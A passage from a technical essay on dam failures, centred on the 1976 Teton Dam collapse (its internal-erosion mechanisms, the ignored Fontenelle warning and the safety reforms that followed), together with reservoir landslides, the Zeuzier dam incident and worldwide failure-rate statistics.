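The committee's survey covered 105 landslides at 50 reservoirs in six countries. At least 75 percent were older landslides, and only 7 percent were known to be first-time slides. Looking for old landslides is therefore a sensible start, although geologists can recognise an old slide more easily than a slope that has never moved, so the survey may have missed some of those slopes. If Dykes and Bromhead are right, Vajont was a first-time slide, and searching only for ancient landslides would not have been the right safeguard. ICOLD also found that developers had identified only about 36 percent of the landslides during project investigations.

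No landslide into a reservoir has since caused losses on the scale of Vajont. Petley searched a database of fatal landslides and found 37 connected with dams and reservoirs between 2003 and 2012, which together killed 500 people. About half of the deaths were in China and a third in India. Only one landslide resembled Vajont. It happened at Qianjiangping, China, in July 2003, during the first filling of the Three Gorges reservoir. After heavy rain, a slope that a brickworks had been quarrying for years slid rapidly along a bedding plane, killing 24 people and destroying 129 houses and four factories.

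Most of the other victims were building the dams. Of the 37 landslides, 46 percent struck construction sites and 30 percent struck workers' housing. Petley concludes that the industry has learned to manage reservoir banks, sometimes at very high cost, but has not protected its workers as carefully. Reservoir banks can still fail unexpectedly, however. By early 2012 the Chinese authorities were monitoring 5,386 sites around the Three Gorges reservoir. Landslides had already occurred at 355 of them, and another 100,000 people faced possible relocation.

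## Teton, 1976: erosion inside an earthfill dam

The designers of Teton Dam knew the main weaknesses of their materials before construction began. In notes from 1967 to 1970, a Bureau of Reclamation engineer described the soil for the core as abundant, cheap, strong and nearly watertight, but also erodible and prone to cracking. The notes listed possible defences, including downstream drains and layers on both sides of the core that would keep a crack from destroying the dam. According to the Independent Panel to Review Cause of Teton Dam Failure, the Bureau left some of these out of the final design. Later investigators found no record of its reasons for doing so.

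### Silt against open joints

The Teton River runs through a steep canyon in welded tuff, a hard rock formed from volcanic ash. Joints cut through the rock in several directions. Most of the steep joints are about a centimetre wide or less, but many are several centimetres wide, and a few are wide enough for a person to enter.

In 1969 the Bureau tested whether grout could seal this rock. The upper 21 metres of the canyon sides took so much grout that the Bureau judged sealing them impractical. Instead it cut a slot through the worst of the rock in each abutment and filled it with the same soil as the core. These key trenches had steep sides and were about 9 metres wide at the bottom and 21 metres deep, deeper than any the Bureau had built before. Under the floor of each trench, workers drilled up to three rows of grout holes to form a curtain. Along the middle row they cast a concrete strip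 about 0.9 metres wide, called the grout cap. The design won an award for its economy, but the award was later withdrawn.

More than half of the dam was silt that the wind had laid down on the plateau beside the canyon. On average, 80 percent of the silt was finer than 0.075 millimetres, and it contained little clay to bind the grains together. The contractor compacted it slightly drier than the moisture content at which it packs most densely, which made it brittle.

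A zone of sand and gravel downstream of the core was supposed to drain away any seepage. It did not extend into the key trenches, where the silt lay directly against the rock with no filter between them. It may not have drained well anywhere. Tests suggested that much of it was almost as impermeable as the core, and the part that survived the failure stood in very steep faces, which clean sand and gravel would not do.

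Workers brushed thin cement grout into some of the joints in the rock surface, but treated none higher than 40 metres below the crest. Neither the designers nor the engineer who liaised with the site knew of this decision until after the failure, according to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a study based on records and interviews with former staff. Crews filled larger cavities with concrete left over from other parts of the project because the contract had no item for treating the foundation. The project's expected benefits were only 1.75 times its cost, and the people who worked on it remembered constant pressure to save money. In 1974 someone proposed spraying the trench walls with concrete, but the Bureau rejected the idea without recording its reasons. The principal designer spent a total of 16 hours at the site during construction.

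The reservoir began to fill in October 1975. In the two months from the beginning of April 1976, meltwater from a heavy snowpack raised the water level by about 43 metres. This was faster than planned, and the Bureau had little control over the rate because the main outlet was unfinished. The dam had no piezometers, and the right abutment had only one observation well downstream of the dam's axis. The Panel thought that slower filling would probably just have delayed the failure. But slower filling, combined with piezometers behind the grout curtain, might have given the operators time to notice the rising pressure and lower the lake.

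### The morning of 5 June

On 3 June clear springs appeared in the right wall of the canyon, about 400 and 460 metres downstream of the dam according to the Panel. Cowboy State Daily's *Scariest Day Of My Entire Life* (2026), which draws on a history the Bureau wrote in 1996, gives the distances as about 180 and 270 metres. The engineers considered the springs normal for a new reservoir, and the Panel later agreed. On the evening of 4 June an inspector looked over the downstream face of the dam until dark and saw nothing wrong. The next morning the dam began to leak on the right side.

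| Time on 5 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 7:00 | Workers see a damp patch or trickle about 40 metres below the crest, and soon afterwards muddy water near the foot of the dam |
| About 8:30 | An engineer estimates the lower flow at 0.6 to 0.8 cubic metres a second |
| About 9:00 | Robert Robison, the engineer in charge of construction, estimates it at 1.4 cubic metres a second |
| About 10:30 | Water breaks out of the face of the dam near the upper leak with a loud burst, from a tunnel 1.8 metres across |
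| 10:43 | The sheriff's office of Fremont County logs a warning that the dam may collapse |
| About 11:00 | A whirlpool appears in the lake, and bulldozers push rock into it |
| About 11:20 | Two other bulldozers, which were trying to fill the hole in the downstream face, fall into it |
| About 11:30 | A sinkhole opens just below the crest |
| 11:55 | The crest collapses |

At 9 a.m. Robison believed that the lower leak came directly from the abutment rock and not through the dam. This was reasonable, since the water emerged among rocks at the side. But the water was muddy, a sign that it was eroding material somewhere along its path. The sheriff's office did not log its warning until just before 10:45 a.m., which still left more than an hour before the collapse. A resident of Rexburg, the largest town in the flood's path, recorded that the water arrived at 2:32 p.m. The flood displaced about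 25,000 people and caused roughly $400 million of damage.

### How a leak becomes a tunnel

Internal erosion needs water that moves fast enough to pick up soil, a way out for the soil, and a roof over the eroded channel that does not collapse. All three conditions were present at Teton. The Panel reconstructed the failure as follows.

1. The lake filled the open joints upstream of the right key trench and pressed on the silt inside it.
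2. Water found a way across the bottom of the trench and washed silt into the joints on the other side. With no filter over those joints, nothing stopped the grains.
3. The growing channel became a tunnel. The compacted silt was easy to erode but strong enough to span the gap, so its roof held. A weaker soil might have caved in, and a sinkhole at the surface could have revealed the problem earlier.
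4. The water passed through a narrow block of rock beside the trench, reached the main core where it rested on the abutment, and eroded a second stretch of tunnel along that contact.
5. For a time, the muddy water drained away unseen through loose rock that the builders had left under the edge of the dam, and through a pile of stone at its foot.
6. During the night of 4 June the flow became too large for these hidden paths, and water appeared at the surface.
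7. The roof of the tunnel then fell in, section by section, from the downstream face back towards the lake, until the crest gave way.

The last stages were so quick because a wider tunnel erodes faster. In a full pipe, the drag of the water on each square metre of wall is

drag = unit weight of water × hydraulic gradient × diameter / 4

At a hydraulic gradient of 3, water flowing through a hole one centimetre wide exerts a drag of about 74 pascals on the wall, while silt with little clay can begin to erode at a few pascals. If the hole doubles in width and the gradient stays the same, the drag doubles and the flow increases almost sixfold. In practice the gradient falls as the hole grows, because the joints can supply only a limited flow of water, but the joints at Teton could supply a large flow.

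The Panel ruled out an earthquake because nearby instruments had recorded none, and it found no sign of unusual ground settlement. It also thought the dam failed too fast for the cause to be the slower form of internal erosion, in which seepage removes soil grain by grain where it flows out. Flowing water must have touched the silt directly, either in a joint or in a crack.

### A leak under the grout cap

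Water may have flowed through joints in the rock just below the grout cap. Where such a joint met the floor of the trench, the water would have scoured a small channel in the silt above it, and these channels could have formed on both sides of the cap. With the lake at its final height, the water pressure at the likely starting point was equal to 31 metres of water. Across the 9-metre floor of the trench, the hydraulic gradient was therefore about 3.4. If the channels carried nearly the full pressure to one side of the cap and drained it on the other, the same drop occurred across only 0.9 metres and the gradient was about 34. Water would then have cut through the silt on top of the cap and joined the two channels.

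The Panel had good evidence that water could get under the cap. Its staff built small ponds over the joints beside the surviving part of the cap and watched water pass beneath it. Tests in new drill holes also showed gaps in the grout curtain. The curtain was no worse than many that engineers had accepted elsewhere, but the designers had expected too much of it.

### A crack in the silt

The other possibility is that the silt in the trench cracked, because parts of it settled unequally or because the water itself forced it apart. Engineers call the second process hydraulic fracturing. It requires

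water pressure > total stress across the crack + tensile strength of the soil

In terms of effective stress, the soil is no longer in compression but in tension, and the tension exceeds what it can bear.

Deep in an ordinary earthfill dam, the weight of the soil above usually keeps the stress high enough to prevent this. In a narrow trench, some of that weight does not reach the bottom. The silt compresses more than the rock on either side, and as it settles, friction along the steep walls supports part of the load, an effect called arching. Steps and overhangs in the trench also caused arching on a smaller scale, and workers could not compact the silt properly beneath the overhangs.

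At 1,500 feet along the dam's axis, the bottom of the trench was about 69 metres below the crest, and that height of silt would exert a vertical stress of about 1,270 kilopascals. If the sideways stress is half the vertical stress, it is about 635 kilopascals, slightly more than the water pressure of 590 kilopascals from the lake at its final level. If the trench walls carry a third of the silt's weight, the sideways stress drops to about 425 kilopascals, which is less than the water pressure. The soil's tensile strength, which the Panel took as about 19 kilopascals, is far too small to make up the difference.

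The Panel calculated the stresses more carefully with the finite-element method, which divides a cross-section into many small pieces and calculates the forces between them. On 20 May, with the lake 14 metres below its final level, the water could have fractured only the lowest 3 metres of fill at 1,500 feet. By 5 June it could also have fractured the fill at 1,370 feet, across the whole width of the trench and up to about 4.6 metres above the floor. The calculation showed no fracturing at 1,270 feet. The dangerous zone therefore appeared where the tunnel formed, no more than about two weeks before the collapse.

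The match is impressive, but the calculation assumed that the full pressure of the lake acted on the upstream side of the silt. If water was leaking through the grout curtain, the real pressure was lower. The Panel pointed out that a perfect curtain would have raised the pressure and made the silt more likely to crack, even though a poor one would have allowed erosion underneath the trench.

### A layer that may have collapsed

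Investigators could check these ideas at the left abutment, which had a similar trench in similar rock and mostly survived. The Interior Department had set up a second investigation, the Interior Review Group, with engineers from five federal agencies. In 1977 the group also named cracking as the most probable cause. Crews then took apart about 670,000 cubic metres of the left side of the dam. They found no sign of internal erosion and no cracks except those that investigators had made in their own tests. They did find thin, loose, wet layers of silt that let through roughly ten times as much water as the silt around them. In 1980 the group changed its view and favoured seepage along the rock, near the top of the grout curtain, or through a loose layer of this kind.

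Leonards and Davidson (1984), in *Reconsideration of Failure Initiating Mechanisms for Teton Dam*, argued that none of these explanations showed why the right side had failed and the left had not. Davidson, a Bureau engineer, had seen no open joints in the floor of the left trench, and inspectors had reported that workers sealed those on the right. Leonards and Davidson also questioned the tests behind the stress calculation. The Panel had inferred the fracture pressure from a borehole that suddenly lost its water, but crews who later dug out the soil around it found neither a fracture at that level nor any trace of the water. In another hole, the calculation predicted a fracture at about 306 kilopascals, but the soil withstood 373.

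Leonards and Davidson proposed that the contractor had placed a layer of unusually dry silt all the way across the right-hand trench. Such a layer can feel firm but may collapse when it gets wet. The layer would have shrunk as lake water soaked into it, while the stiffer silt above arched over it. With less stress holding the two together, water could have split them apart and opened a path from the upstream joints to the downstream ones within hours or days.

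This would explain both the speed of the failure and its location, but the evidence for the layer is thin. Leonards and Davidson searched the construction records and found only one place, close to where the failure began, where dry silt might have formed a continuous layer across the trench. But the ten tests from that place ranged from 2.2 percent too dry to 1.4 percent too wet, and the average for the entire core was 1.3 percent too dry. The pair suggested that inspectors could have misjudged how much water this silt needed, which would make the layer drier than recorded. Their laboratory results were also mixed. When wetted, a sample from Teton shrank by only 0.3 percent, and the stress needed to hold it in place fell by 15 percent. For a silt from Nebraska, the figures were 3.9 percent and 39 percent. An earlier test on looser but less dry Teton silt had given a more worrying shrinkage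 of 2.6 percent.

The comparison with the left abutment is also less decisive than it seems, because whichever side failed first would empty the lake before the other could fail. When the dam failed, reservoir water had already crossed the grout cap on the left in several places.

### Why the Panel did not need to choose

The Panel reported on 31 December 1976, after about six months of work. It concluded that probably no one would ever know whether the leak had started under the cap, in a crack, or in both, because the flood had carried away that section of the dam. It did not consider this a serious gap. In its view, many combinations of details could have destroyed the dam, not just some unforeseeable one, and the designers had neither anticipated them nor provided adequate defences. The Panel thought they should have assumed that water would get past the trench and the curtain, and made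 that water harmless "irrespective of the reasons".

The Interior Review Group blamed the builders more than the Panel did. It found overhangs that the specifications prohibited and loose, dry silt that inspectors had accepted. But according to an analysis published with its findings, these faults would probably not have mattered much if the design had protected the core.

Leonards and Davidson objected that engineers who do not know how a dam failed cannot tell which defences are worth their cost, and may even add features that make fracturing more likely. This is a fair point about economy, but it does not weaken the case for a filter at Teton. A filter on the downstream side of the silt would have worked against every proposed mechanism, and Leonards and Davidson supported one themselves.

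### How a filter stops erosion

A sand filter catches soil that washes out of a crack in the core, though it does not prevent the crack. Water carries silt through the core to the face of the filter, where the larger grains lodge in the gaps between the grains of sand. The narrowed gaps then trap smaller grains, and a thin layer of silt builds up. This layer slows the flow to a seep, and the clear water passes through the filter to a drain.

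The smaller grains in a filter control the size of its gaps, so engineers describe a filter by its D15, the grain size that 15 percent of it by weight is finer than. They describe the soil by its d85, the size that 85 percent is finer than. Karl Terzaghi worked out a rule relating these two sizes before the Second World War. The modern version comes mainly from experiments in the 1980s by James Sherard and Lorn Dunnigan, who forced water through a pinhole in a soil sample and looked for the coarsest sand that kept the hole from eroding.

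| Share of the soil finer than 0.075 mm | Largest D15 allowed for the filter |
|---|---|
| More than 85% | 9 × d85 |
| 40 to 85% | 0.7 mm |
| 15 to 39% | Between 0.7 mm and 4 × d85, depending on the share |
| Less than 15% | 4 × d85 |

The average Teton silt, with 80 percent of its grains below 0.075 millimetres, would need a filter with a D15 of at most 0.7 millimetres. Some batches were finer, with up to 95 percent of their grains below 0.075 millimetres. If such a batch has a d85 of 0.05 millimetres, the limit on the filter's D15 falls to 0.45 millimetres. Engineers also lower the limit for soils that break up easily in still water, as Teton's may have done. To let water escape, the filter's D15 should be at least four or five times the soil's 15 percent size and never below 0.1 millimetres. No more than about 5 percent of the filter should be finer than 0.075 millimetres.

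A clean sand with a D15 between 0.1 and 0.45 millimetres would therefore have suited all of the silt. Many ordinary concrete sands meet this requirement. According to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, the sand and gravel downstream of Teton's core was fine enough to hold the silt back but contained too much fine material to drain. Samples from the remains contained 5 to 11 percent. Before placing a filter in the key trenches, workers would have had to seal the wider joints with concrete, because the sand could have washed into them.

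The Army Corps of Engineers was doing just that at Ririe Dam, also near Rexburg, while the Bureau built Teton. Ririe also has a silt core on fractured volcanic rock, but the Corps put a sand filter and a gravel drain behind the core, brushed cement into the cracks, and filled the cavities with concrete. When excavation revealed worse rock than expected, the Corps stopped for a year to redesign the dam and added more than 4 million dollars to a planned cost of 11 million. The dam has performed well since, and the flow from its drains has decreased. Ririe is somewhat lower than Teton and clay fills many of its joints, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that the defences Teton lacked were affordable and already in use nearby.

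### Fontenelle, 1965

The Bureau had received a warning at Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming, a 42-metre-high earthfill dam it finished in 1964. The sandstone of the right abutment had upright joints up to 30 centimetres wide. As at Teton, the Bureau relied on a grout curtain, a narrow concrete cap and carefully compacted soil, and left the joints in the rock surface unsealed. During the first filling, water leaked through both abutments, and soil washed or slid away twice beside the spillway and twice at the river outlet. The engineers treated these as minor slope problems.

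On 3 September 1965, water began to carry away a large part of Fontenelle Dam beside the spillway. The operators opened all the outlets and lowered the lake by more than a metre a day until the erosion stopped. They were able to save the dam because its outlets were large. Teton's main outlet was still unfinished when the dam began to leak, and the dam breached only about five hours after the first muddy water appeared. Fontenelle's core may also have helped, because it contained gravel and more clay, and probably eroded more slowly than Teton's windblown silt.

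That November Kenneth Lane, a senior Corps engineer, visited the site with Fred Walker, head of the Bureau's earth dams branch. In a memorandum to the Bureau's chief engineer, Barney Bellport, Lane explained that water had come through the open joints, crossed the top of the grout cap and eroded the soil in contact with the rock. The Panel later suspected a very similar leak under the grout cap at Teton. Lane recommended treating fractured abutments much more conservatively and having designers inspect foundations during construction. The Corps' Kansas City district then added filters downstream of the cutoff trenches in all the dams it was designing or building.

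The Bureau changed nothing in its designs. In a paper for ICOLD's 1967 congress, Bellport located the weakness in the abutment, not in the dam. He was half right, but he missed that the soil had failed where it touched the rock. *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam* reports that designers who worked for the Bureau at the time recalled hearing of an incident at Fontenelle but never learning what had happened. The design groups in Denver rarely discussed each other's work, outsiders did not review it, and engineers did not customarily publish their own mistakes. The Bureau had also built dams since 1902 without losing one, so its engineers saw little reason to doubt the standard design.

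The study reports some indication that people in the Bureau deliberately concealed the incident, but gives no names or documents. Bellport and Walker both had Lane's diagnosis, but the organisation had no routine for turning a near-failure into a new rule, which explains what happened without any concealment. Former construction staff said they would have tried to change Teton if they had known the details. That is easy to say afterwards, and the same people remembered how hard it was to spend extra money.

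### What changed

At a congressional hearing in August 1976, Representative Leo Ryan asked whether the Bureau ever stopped a dam after work had begun. Harold Arthur, its director of design and construction, admitted that it had never stopped one after construction of the dam itself had started. The following January, the head of the Bureau, Gilbert Stamm, told a Senate subcommittee that the narrow key trench had probably set off the failure, and that cost was the reason the Bureau had not given the trench gentler slopes.

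By 1980 the Bureau had carried out the investigators' recommendations. It brought in outside reviewers, sent designers to the site far more often, and asked designers and geologists to approve foundations before anyone covered them with soil. It adopted filters and drains to guard against leaks it could not rule out, sealed open joints under the core, and installed instruments to measure pressure and seepage. It also created a dam safety office to examine its existing dams. Many of them had poorly filtered cores or foundations that let too much water through, and correcting these faults used much of the office's resources. At Fontenelle, the Bureau built a concrete wall from the crest down into the foundation in the late 1980s.

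The reforms went beyond the Bureau. On 23 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered every federal agency that built, owned or regulated dams to review its safety practices, and had independent experts examine the results. This review led to the *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* of June 1979. Under these guidelines, each agency should put an identifiable person in charge of dam safety, have designs reviewed by engineers who did not produce them, record the reasons for its decisions, inspect and monitor its dams, and prepare emergency plans. A month later Carter made the new Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for coordinating this work. The guidelines are about management and do not prescribe a particular filter or factor of safety, so their effect depends on how seriously each agency takes them.

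Congress also passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in November 1978, which authorised 100 million dollars to repair the Bureau's older dams. Most American dams, however, belong to other owners. In November 1977 the small Kelly Barnes Dam in Georgia failed and killed 39 people at a college below it, which led Carter to order the Corps to begin inspecting non-federal dams that could endanger lives. A 1972 law had called for these inspections, but Congress had barely funded them. By 1981 inspectors had examined about 8,800 dams and found roughly a third of them unsafe.

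On 5 June 2026, fifty years after the failure, the Bureau of Reclamation opened an overlook above the site with panels about the disaster and the safety programme that followed. The Bureau itself calls that programme a model for the world. GeoPrac's *50 Years Since the Teton Dam Failure* (2026), a note on a website for geotechnical engineers, calls the failure one of the most important case histories in the field.

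## How the lessons spread, and whether dams became safer

Engineers learned little from Teton that they did not already know. Thomas Leps, who had served on the Independent Panel, later drew six lessons from the failure, including protecting the core with filters, not relying on a single grout curtain and sending the designer to the site. Miedema writes in *Selected Case Histories of Dam Failures and Accidents Caused by Internal Erosion*, a study for the Bureau of Reclamation, that Leps regarded these lessons as reminders of points that engineers sometimes ignore or forget.

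The four disasters differed in how much they revealed and in how fast practice changed afterwards.

| Dam | Already known | New | Main investigators | Agreement on the cause | Time until practice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Francis, 1928 | Weak schist; uplift, which had destroyed a dam in 1911 | Little | State and city committees, a coroner's jury | Partial: early reports blamed the wrong side, and the trigger is uncertain | Outside review: 17 months. Regular allowance for uplift: about two decades |
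| Malpasset, 1959 | Uplift and drains in gravity dams | Thrust can make rock nearly watertight and trap water under pressure | A ministry panel, two court panels, the designer's firm, university researchers | Broad, since 1967 | State review and drained abutments: about 7 years |
| Vajont, 1963 | A huge mass was creeping; landslides raise waves in lakes | The speed of so large a slide | A parliamentary inquiry, courts, researchers in several countries | None on whether the slide was old or new | Drainage of the Downie Slide: 11 years. ICOLD guidance: almost four decades |
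| Teton, 1976 | Silt erodes; filters stop it; Fontenelle had nearly failed in a similar way | Almost nothing | An independent panel, a federal review group | Good in outline, none on the trigger | Federal guidelines: 3 years. The Bureau's own reforms: 4 years |

### New science, neglected science and outside checks

Malpasset produced the most new science, though Bellier published the first full explanation almost eight years after the failure. The lesson then spread quickly, because Londe had given engineers a calculation they could repeat for their own dams. ICOLD's *Dam Surveillance*, a collection of case histories, describes Londe's method as a standard part of arch dam design.

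Most of the other lessons were already known to some engineers, who understood the use of drains before Malpasset failed and of filters before Teton failed. The Bureau had received a correct diagnosis of the trouble at Fontenelle and changed nothing, so another scientific paper would not have prevented the Teton failure.

Laws about who must check a dam changed faster than design habits did, although the comparison somewhat favors laws because their changes are easier to date. The reforms also applied only within the lawmakers' authority. California's 1929 law ended the exemption for cities but did not cover federal dams. ASDSO (2020), a report from the association of American state dam regulators, notes that for several decades no federal law or policy governed the oversight of dams, although federal agencies were building tens of thousands of them, including Teton. The federal government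 took fifty years longer than California to adopt the rule that a builder should not be the only judge of a dam. A similar gap in French law had affected Malpasset.

Outside review is no guarantee either, since an official commission supervised Vajont.

### Peck on the causes that are not technical

In 1973, three years before Teton Dam failed, Ralph Peck wrote about neglected knowledge in an essay on the quality of embankment dams (dams of earth or rock). Peck, an American authority on soil mechanics who later sat on the Teton panel, argued that the non-technical causes of poor dams "are more numerous and more serious than the technical causes". He traced most of them to the attitudes and actions of the people closest to a project: the owner, designer, builder and technical consultant.

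James Sherard, later known for his filter experiments, visited the ruins of Teton Dam in September 1976 and asked the inspectors why crews had stopped filling the open joints on the right abutment. They told him that their superiors had ordered it, although many joints were still open. Those joints had been visible for about two years before the dam covered them. Sherard called this a bureaucracy problem. According to Miedema's summary of his account, the Bureau of Reclamation suffered from inbreeding, restricted its engineers' travel, hired no consultants and had no independent group to challenge its designs.

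Peck's claim about numbers is hard to test because a bad attitude causes a dam to fail only through a technical fault. ICOLD (2019), a statistical study of failures worldwide, assigned an organisational cause to 217 of them. It attributed 162 to inadequate design, 27 to operation, 18 to construction and 10 to maintenance. But it counted designs as inadequate even if they had met the standards of their day, so the 162 include failures caused by the limits of knowledge at the time as well as by carelessness.

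Alvi (2023), writing about human factors in dam failures, emphasises conflicting demands more than attitudes. Engineers must keep a dam safe while limiting its cost and meeting deadlines, and they often feel bound to save money even when nobody asks them to. Alvi concludes that such double binds limit how far it is reasonable to blame individuals. This fits Teton, where former staff remembered constant pressure to economise. It may also explain why outside reviewers help, since they are not responsible for the budget, even if they are no cleverer than the designers.

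### How the knowledge travelled

ICOLD published its first worldwide collection of failures in 1974, 46 years after its founding. *Lessons from Dam Incidents* covered 266 incidents from before 1966, about 90 of them failures, and gave St. Francis, Malpasset and Vajont more space than most. A successor in 1983 described 1,105 cases of deterioration. ICOLD's *Dam Failures* (1995), usually known as Bulletin 99, listed 179 failures. The 2019 study updates that bulletin and lists 322 failures. CRC Press has published the study as a book, ICOLD (2026).

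The three earlier collections contained contradictory figures, and the later ones omitted some failures listed in the 1974 volume. The update merged the collections and added 65 failures from before 1993 that were missing from all three.

An international workshop at Purdue University brought the competing explanations together. It probably took place in 1985, although accounts of Malpasset date it to 1982. Gerald Leonards edited the papers, which filled four issues of the journal *Engineering Geology* in 1987. Londe wrote about Malpasset, and Sherard, Leps and several others wrote about Teton. In their paper, Bolton Seed and Michael Duncan listed seven possible triggers for the Teton failure, including the collapse of a dry layer of silt, which Leonards and Davidson had proposed in 1984.

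Engineers also learned from the many dams that nearly failed. Miedema cites a database of 11,192 embankment dams built up to 1986, which Foster, Fell and Spannagle compiled at the University of New South Wales. Internal erosion had caused 76 failures and 218 accidents that stopped short of failure. Erosion of soil from the dam into its foundation, as at Teton, accounted for 4 of the failures and 31 of the accidents. Miedema read more than a hundred case histories of internal erosion and selected ten for Bureau engineers to compare with their own dams.

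Short case histories reach more readers than long reports, but they can also pass on mistakes. ICOLD's *Dam Surveillance* summarises 71 cases from 22 countries on about a page each, and covers nine benchmark cases, including Malpasset, Vajont and Teton, at greater length. The one-page format honours Peck, who told his students that no project was too complicated for a single sheet. The chapter on Teton gives the bottom of the key trench as 0.8 metres wide, when it was about 9 metres; the writer may have confused it with the concrete grout cap. The chapter on Vajont begins its lessons with the danger of reactivating ancient landslides and does not mention the argument that the slide was new.

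### Zeuzier, 1978

One of the nine benchmark cases, Zeuzier in the Swiss Alps, is a success. It is an arch dam 156 metres high, more than twice the height of Malpasset, with a reservoir of about the same volume. Engineers read three pendulums in the dam every month and compared its movement with what they expected from the water level and temperature. They accepted differences of up to a millimetre. For two decades after its completion in 1957, the dam behaved as they had predicted.

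In early December 1978 the readings showed the crest moving upstream, although the nearly full reservoir should have been pushing it downstream. The movement exceeded 5 millimetres by January and 20 by the end of March. The lake was already falling as part of its yearly cycle, and according to ISSMGE's *Gotthard Base Tunnel*, the operators were immediately ordered to empty it quickly. Snow delayed a full survey until spring, when it showed that the crest had sunk by almost 10 centimetres and that the valley had narrowed by almost 7, which squeezed the arch and bent it upstream. Cracks up to 15 millimetres wide opened in the concrete.

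The cause was an exploratory road tunnel 1.4 kilometres away that was draining water from deep in the rock. As the pore pressure fell, the effective stress rose and the rock compressed, so the ground at Zeuzier sank in a bowl 2 to 3 kilometres across. Malpasset had failed from the opposite problem, excessive pore pressure. The dam's movement closely tracked the total amount of water drained into the tunnel, and a mathematical model of the fractured rock confirmed the link. The tunnellers stopped work in March 1979. Workers repaired the cracks with epoxy resin between 1982 and 1984, and the operators then refilled the lake in stages, reaching the normal level in the summer of 1987.

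Nobody knows whether Zeuzier would have failed if the lake had stayed full. The Swiss engineers did not detect the abnormal movement immediately; later analysis traced its start to the end of September. But they had a prediction to compare with the readings, and someone was responsible for comparing them. At Malpasset, the last survey took four months to reach the authorities, who filed it. Swiss practice now calls for precautions whenever anyone tunnels within 3 or 4 kilometres of a dam, and engineers detected movement at the Nalps dam during work on the nearby Gotthard tunnel.

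Instruments can't help prevent a failure if those in charge ignore them. At Zoeknog, a new earthfill dam in South Africa, gauges showed dangerous pore pressures, but nobody acted on the readings. The dam failed in 1993, 17 years after Teton. Miedema lists poor compaction, an untreated foundation and erosion beside an outlet pipe as problems at the dam.

### Failure rates

The fullest figures come from ICOLD's update. It defines a failure as an uncontrolled release of the reservoir or a total loss of the dam's integrity, covers mainly dams at least 15 metres high, and ends in May 2018. The last column below combines its counts with the share of failures it reports as coming within five years.

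| Period of construction | Dams built | Failed by 2018 | Share that failed | Share that failed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1900 | 1,588 | 67 | 4.22% | 1.3% |
| 1901–1925 | 2,220 | 73 | 3.29% | 1.7% |
| 1926–1950 | 3,567 | 41 | 1.15% | 0.53% |
| 1951–1975 | 12,349 | 73 | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| 1976–2000 | 11,105 | 32 | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| After 2000 | 2,641 | 10 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Older dams have had more time to fail, so the early failure rate in the last column is the fairer comparison. That rate was about ten times lower for dams from the last quarter of the twentieth century than for dams from the first. The largest drop, about two-thirds, came between the first and second quarters, before Malpasset, Vajont and Teton. The rate then fell by another third, and halved after 1975.

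The rise after 2000 is based on only ten failures, but at the previous rate there would have been four or five. ICOLD suggests that the internet has made failures easier to detect. New dams may also be slow to appear in the register, which would make the failure rate look too high.

ICOLD also divides the number of failures in each period by the number of dams standing at the end of it. This rate fell from 1.42 percent in 1901–1925 to 0.20 percent in 1976–2000 and 0.12 percent since then. The last drop is partly because the final period lasted less than 18 years, while the others lasted 25. Over 25 years at the same pace, the rate would be about 0.17 percent.

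These totals are weak evidence about the effect of the four disasters in particular. For Teton, the relevant figure is the share of embankment dams destroyed by internal erosion, which was 2.0 percent for those built in 1901–1925 (20 of 990), 0.19 percent for 1951–1975 (16 of 8,538) and 0.13 percent for 1976–2000 (12 of 9,034). The filters that became standard after Teton may have contributed to the last drop, but most of the progress came earlier. For concrete and masonry dams, ICOLD attributes just one failure in each construction period since 1901 to loss of foundation support, which is too few to show an effect of St. Francis or Malpasset.

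### Other explanations for the fall

Better machinery and materials account for part of the improvement. According to Miedema, before about 1930 builders compacted some earth dams with sheep, cattle and wagons, and dumped the soil for others without compacting it. Heavy rollers later made dams denser and stronger, whether or not their designers knew about the St. Francis failure. Concrete also replaced masonry, the material used in two-thirds of the gravity dams that failed. But good compaction alone was not enough. Stockton Creek Dam in California was well compacted and stood on sound rock, yet it failed in 1950 when its reservoir filled quickly and water entered a crack beside a step in the abutment.

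The aging of the world's dams would also have lowered the number of failures per standing dam, even if each new dam had been as dangerous as before, because about half of all failures happen in the first five years. In 1975 more than 60 percent of the dams in ICOLD's figures were less than 25 years old, whereas by 2018 only 8 percent dated from after 2000. This aging does not affect the early failure rates in the table, which also fell.

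Incomplete records are the hardest problem. Asia has 35,176 of the 59,071 dams in ICOLD's register but a reported failure rate of 0.19 percent, against 0.79 to 1.46 percent on the other continents with recorded failures. ICOLD found this so implausible that it excluded nearly 24,000 Asian dams from its analysis. Dupuis (2023) tried to correct for missing failures by assuming that the records include every failure that killed someone. This raised the total by 6 percent, from 2,543 to 2,694, which is far too little to change the long-term trend. But if deadly failures are also missing from the records, the correction is too small.

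ICOLD's list of dam failures may well be incomplete, especially for China. In *Global Study of Tailings Dam Failures by Statistical and Remote Sensing Methods*, Rana estimated that between 394 and 608 large reservoirs failed worldwide from 1965 to 2020. Even the lower figure exceeds the 322 failures that ICOLD lists for all of history. Rana found that 1.2 to 1.8 percent of large reservoirs had failed, or at least 0.7 percent without China, and that this share had stayed fairly constant because failures and new construction declined together.

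Rana's result conflicts with ICOLD's less than it seems to, because Rana's figures begin in the mid-1960s, after St. Francis, Malpasset and Vajont, and cannot show how much safer dams had already become. *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*, the University of Waterloo's summary of the research, says the study starts then because several major failures had made it a critical time for dam engineering, and because satellites were beginning to make failures easier to document. Together, the two studies support a large improvement before the 1960s and a smaller, less certain one since.

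Both leave out most small dams. NPDP's *Dam Failures in the U.S.* counts 1,645 failures between 1848 and 2017, 1,546 of which involved dams less than 15 metres high. Most did little harm, but the failure of the 13-metre-high Kelly Barnes Dam was deadly.

### Old errors and new ones

In February 2017 the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States, broke apart while releasing floodwater. When the emergency spillway also began to erode, the authorities told more than 180,000 people to leave. The dam held and nobody died. Water had entered cracks and joints in the concrete chute and lifted its slabs, some of which rested on weathered rock that the designers had treated as sound. Uplift and misjudged rock had again caused damage, at a dam supervised by the state agency that California created because of St. Francis.

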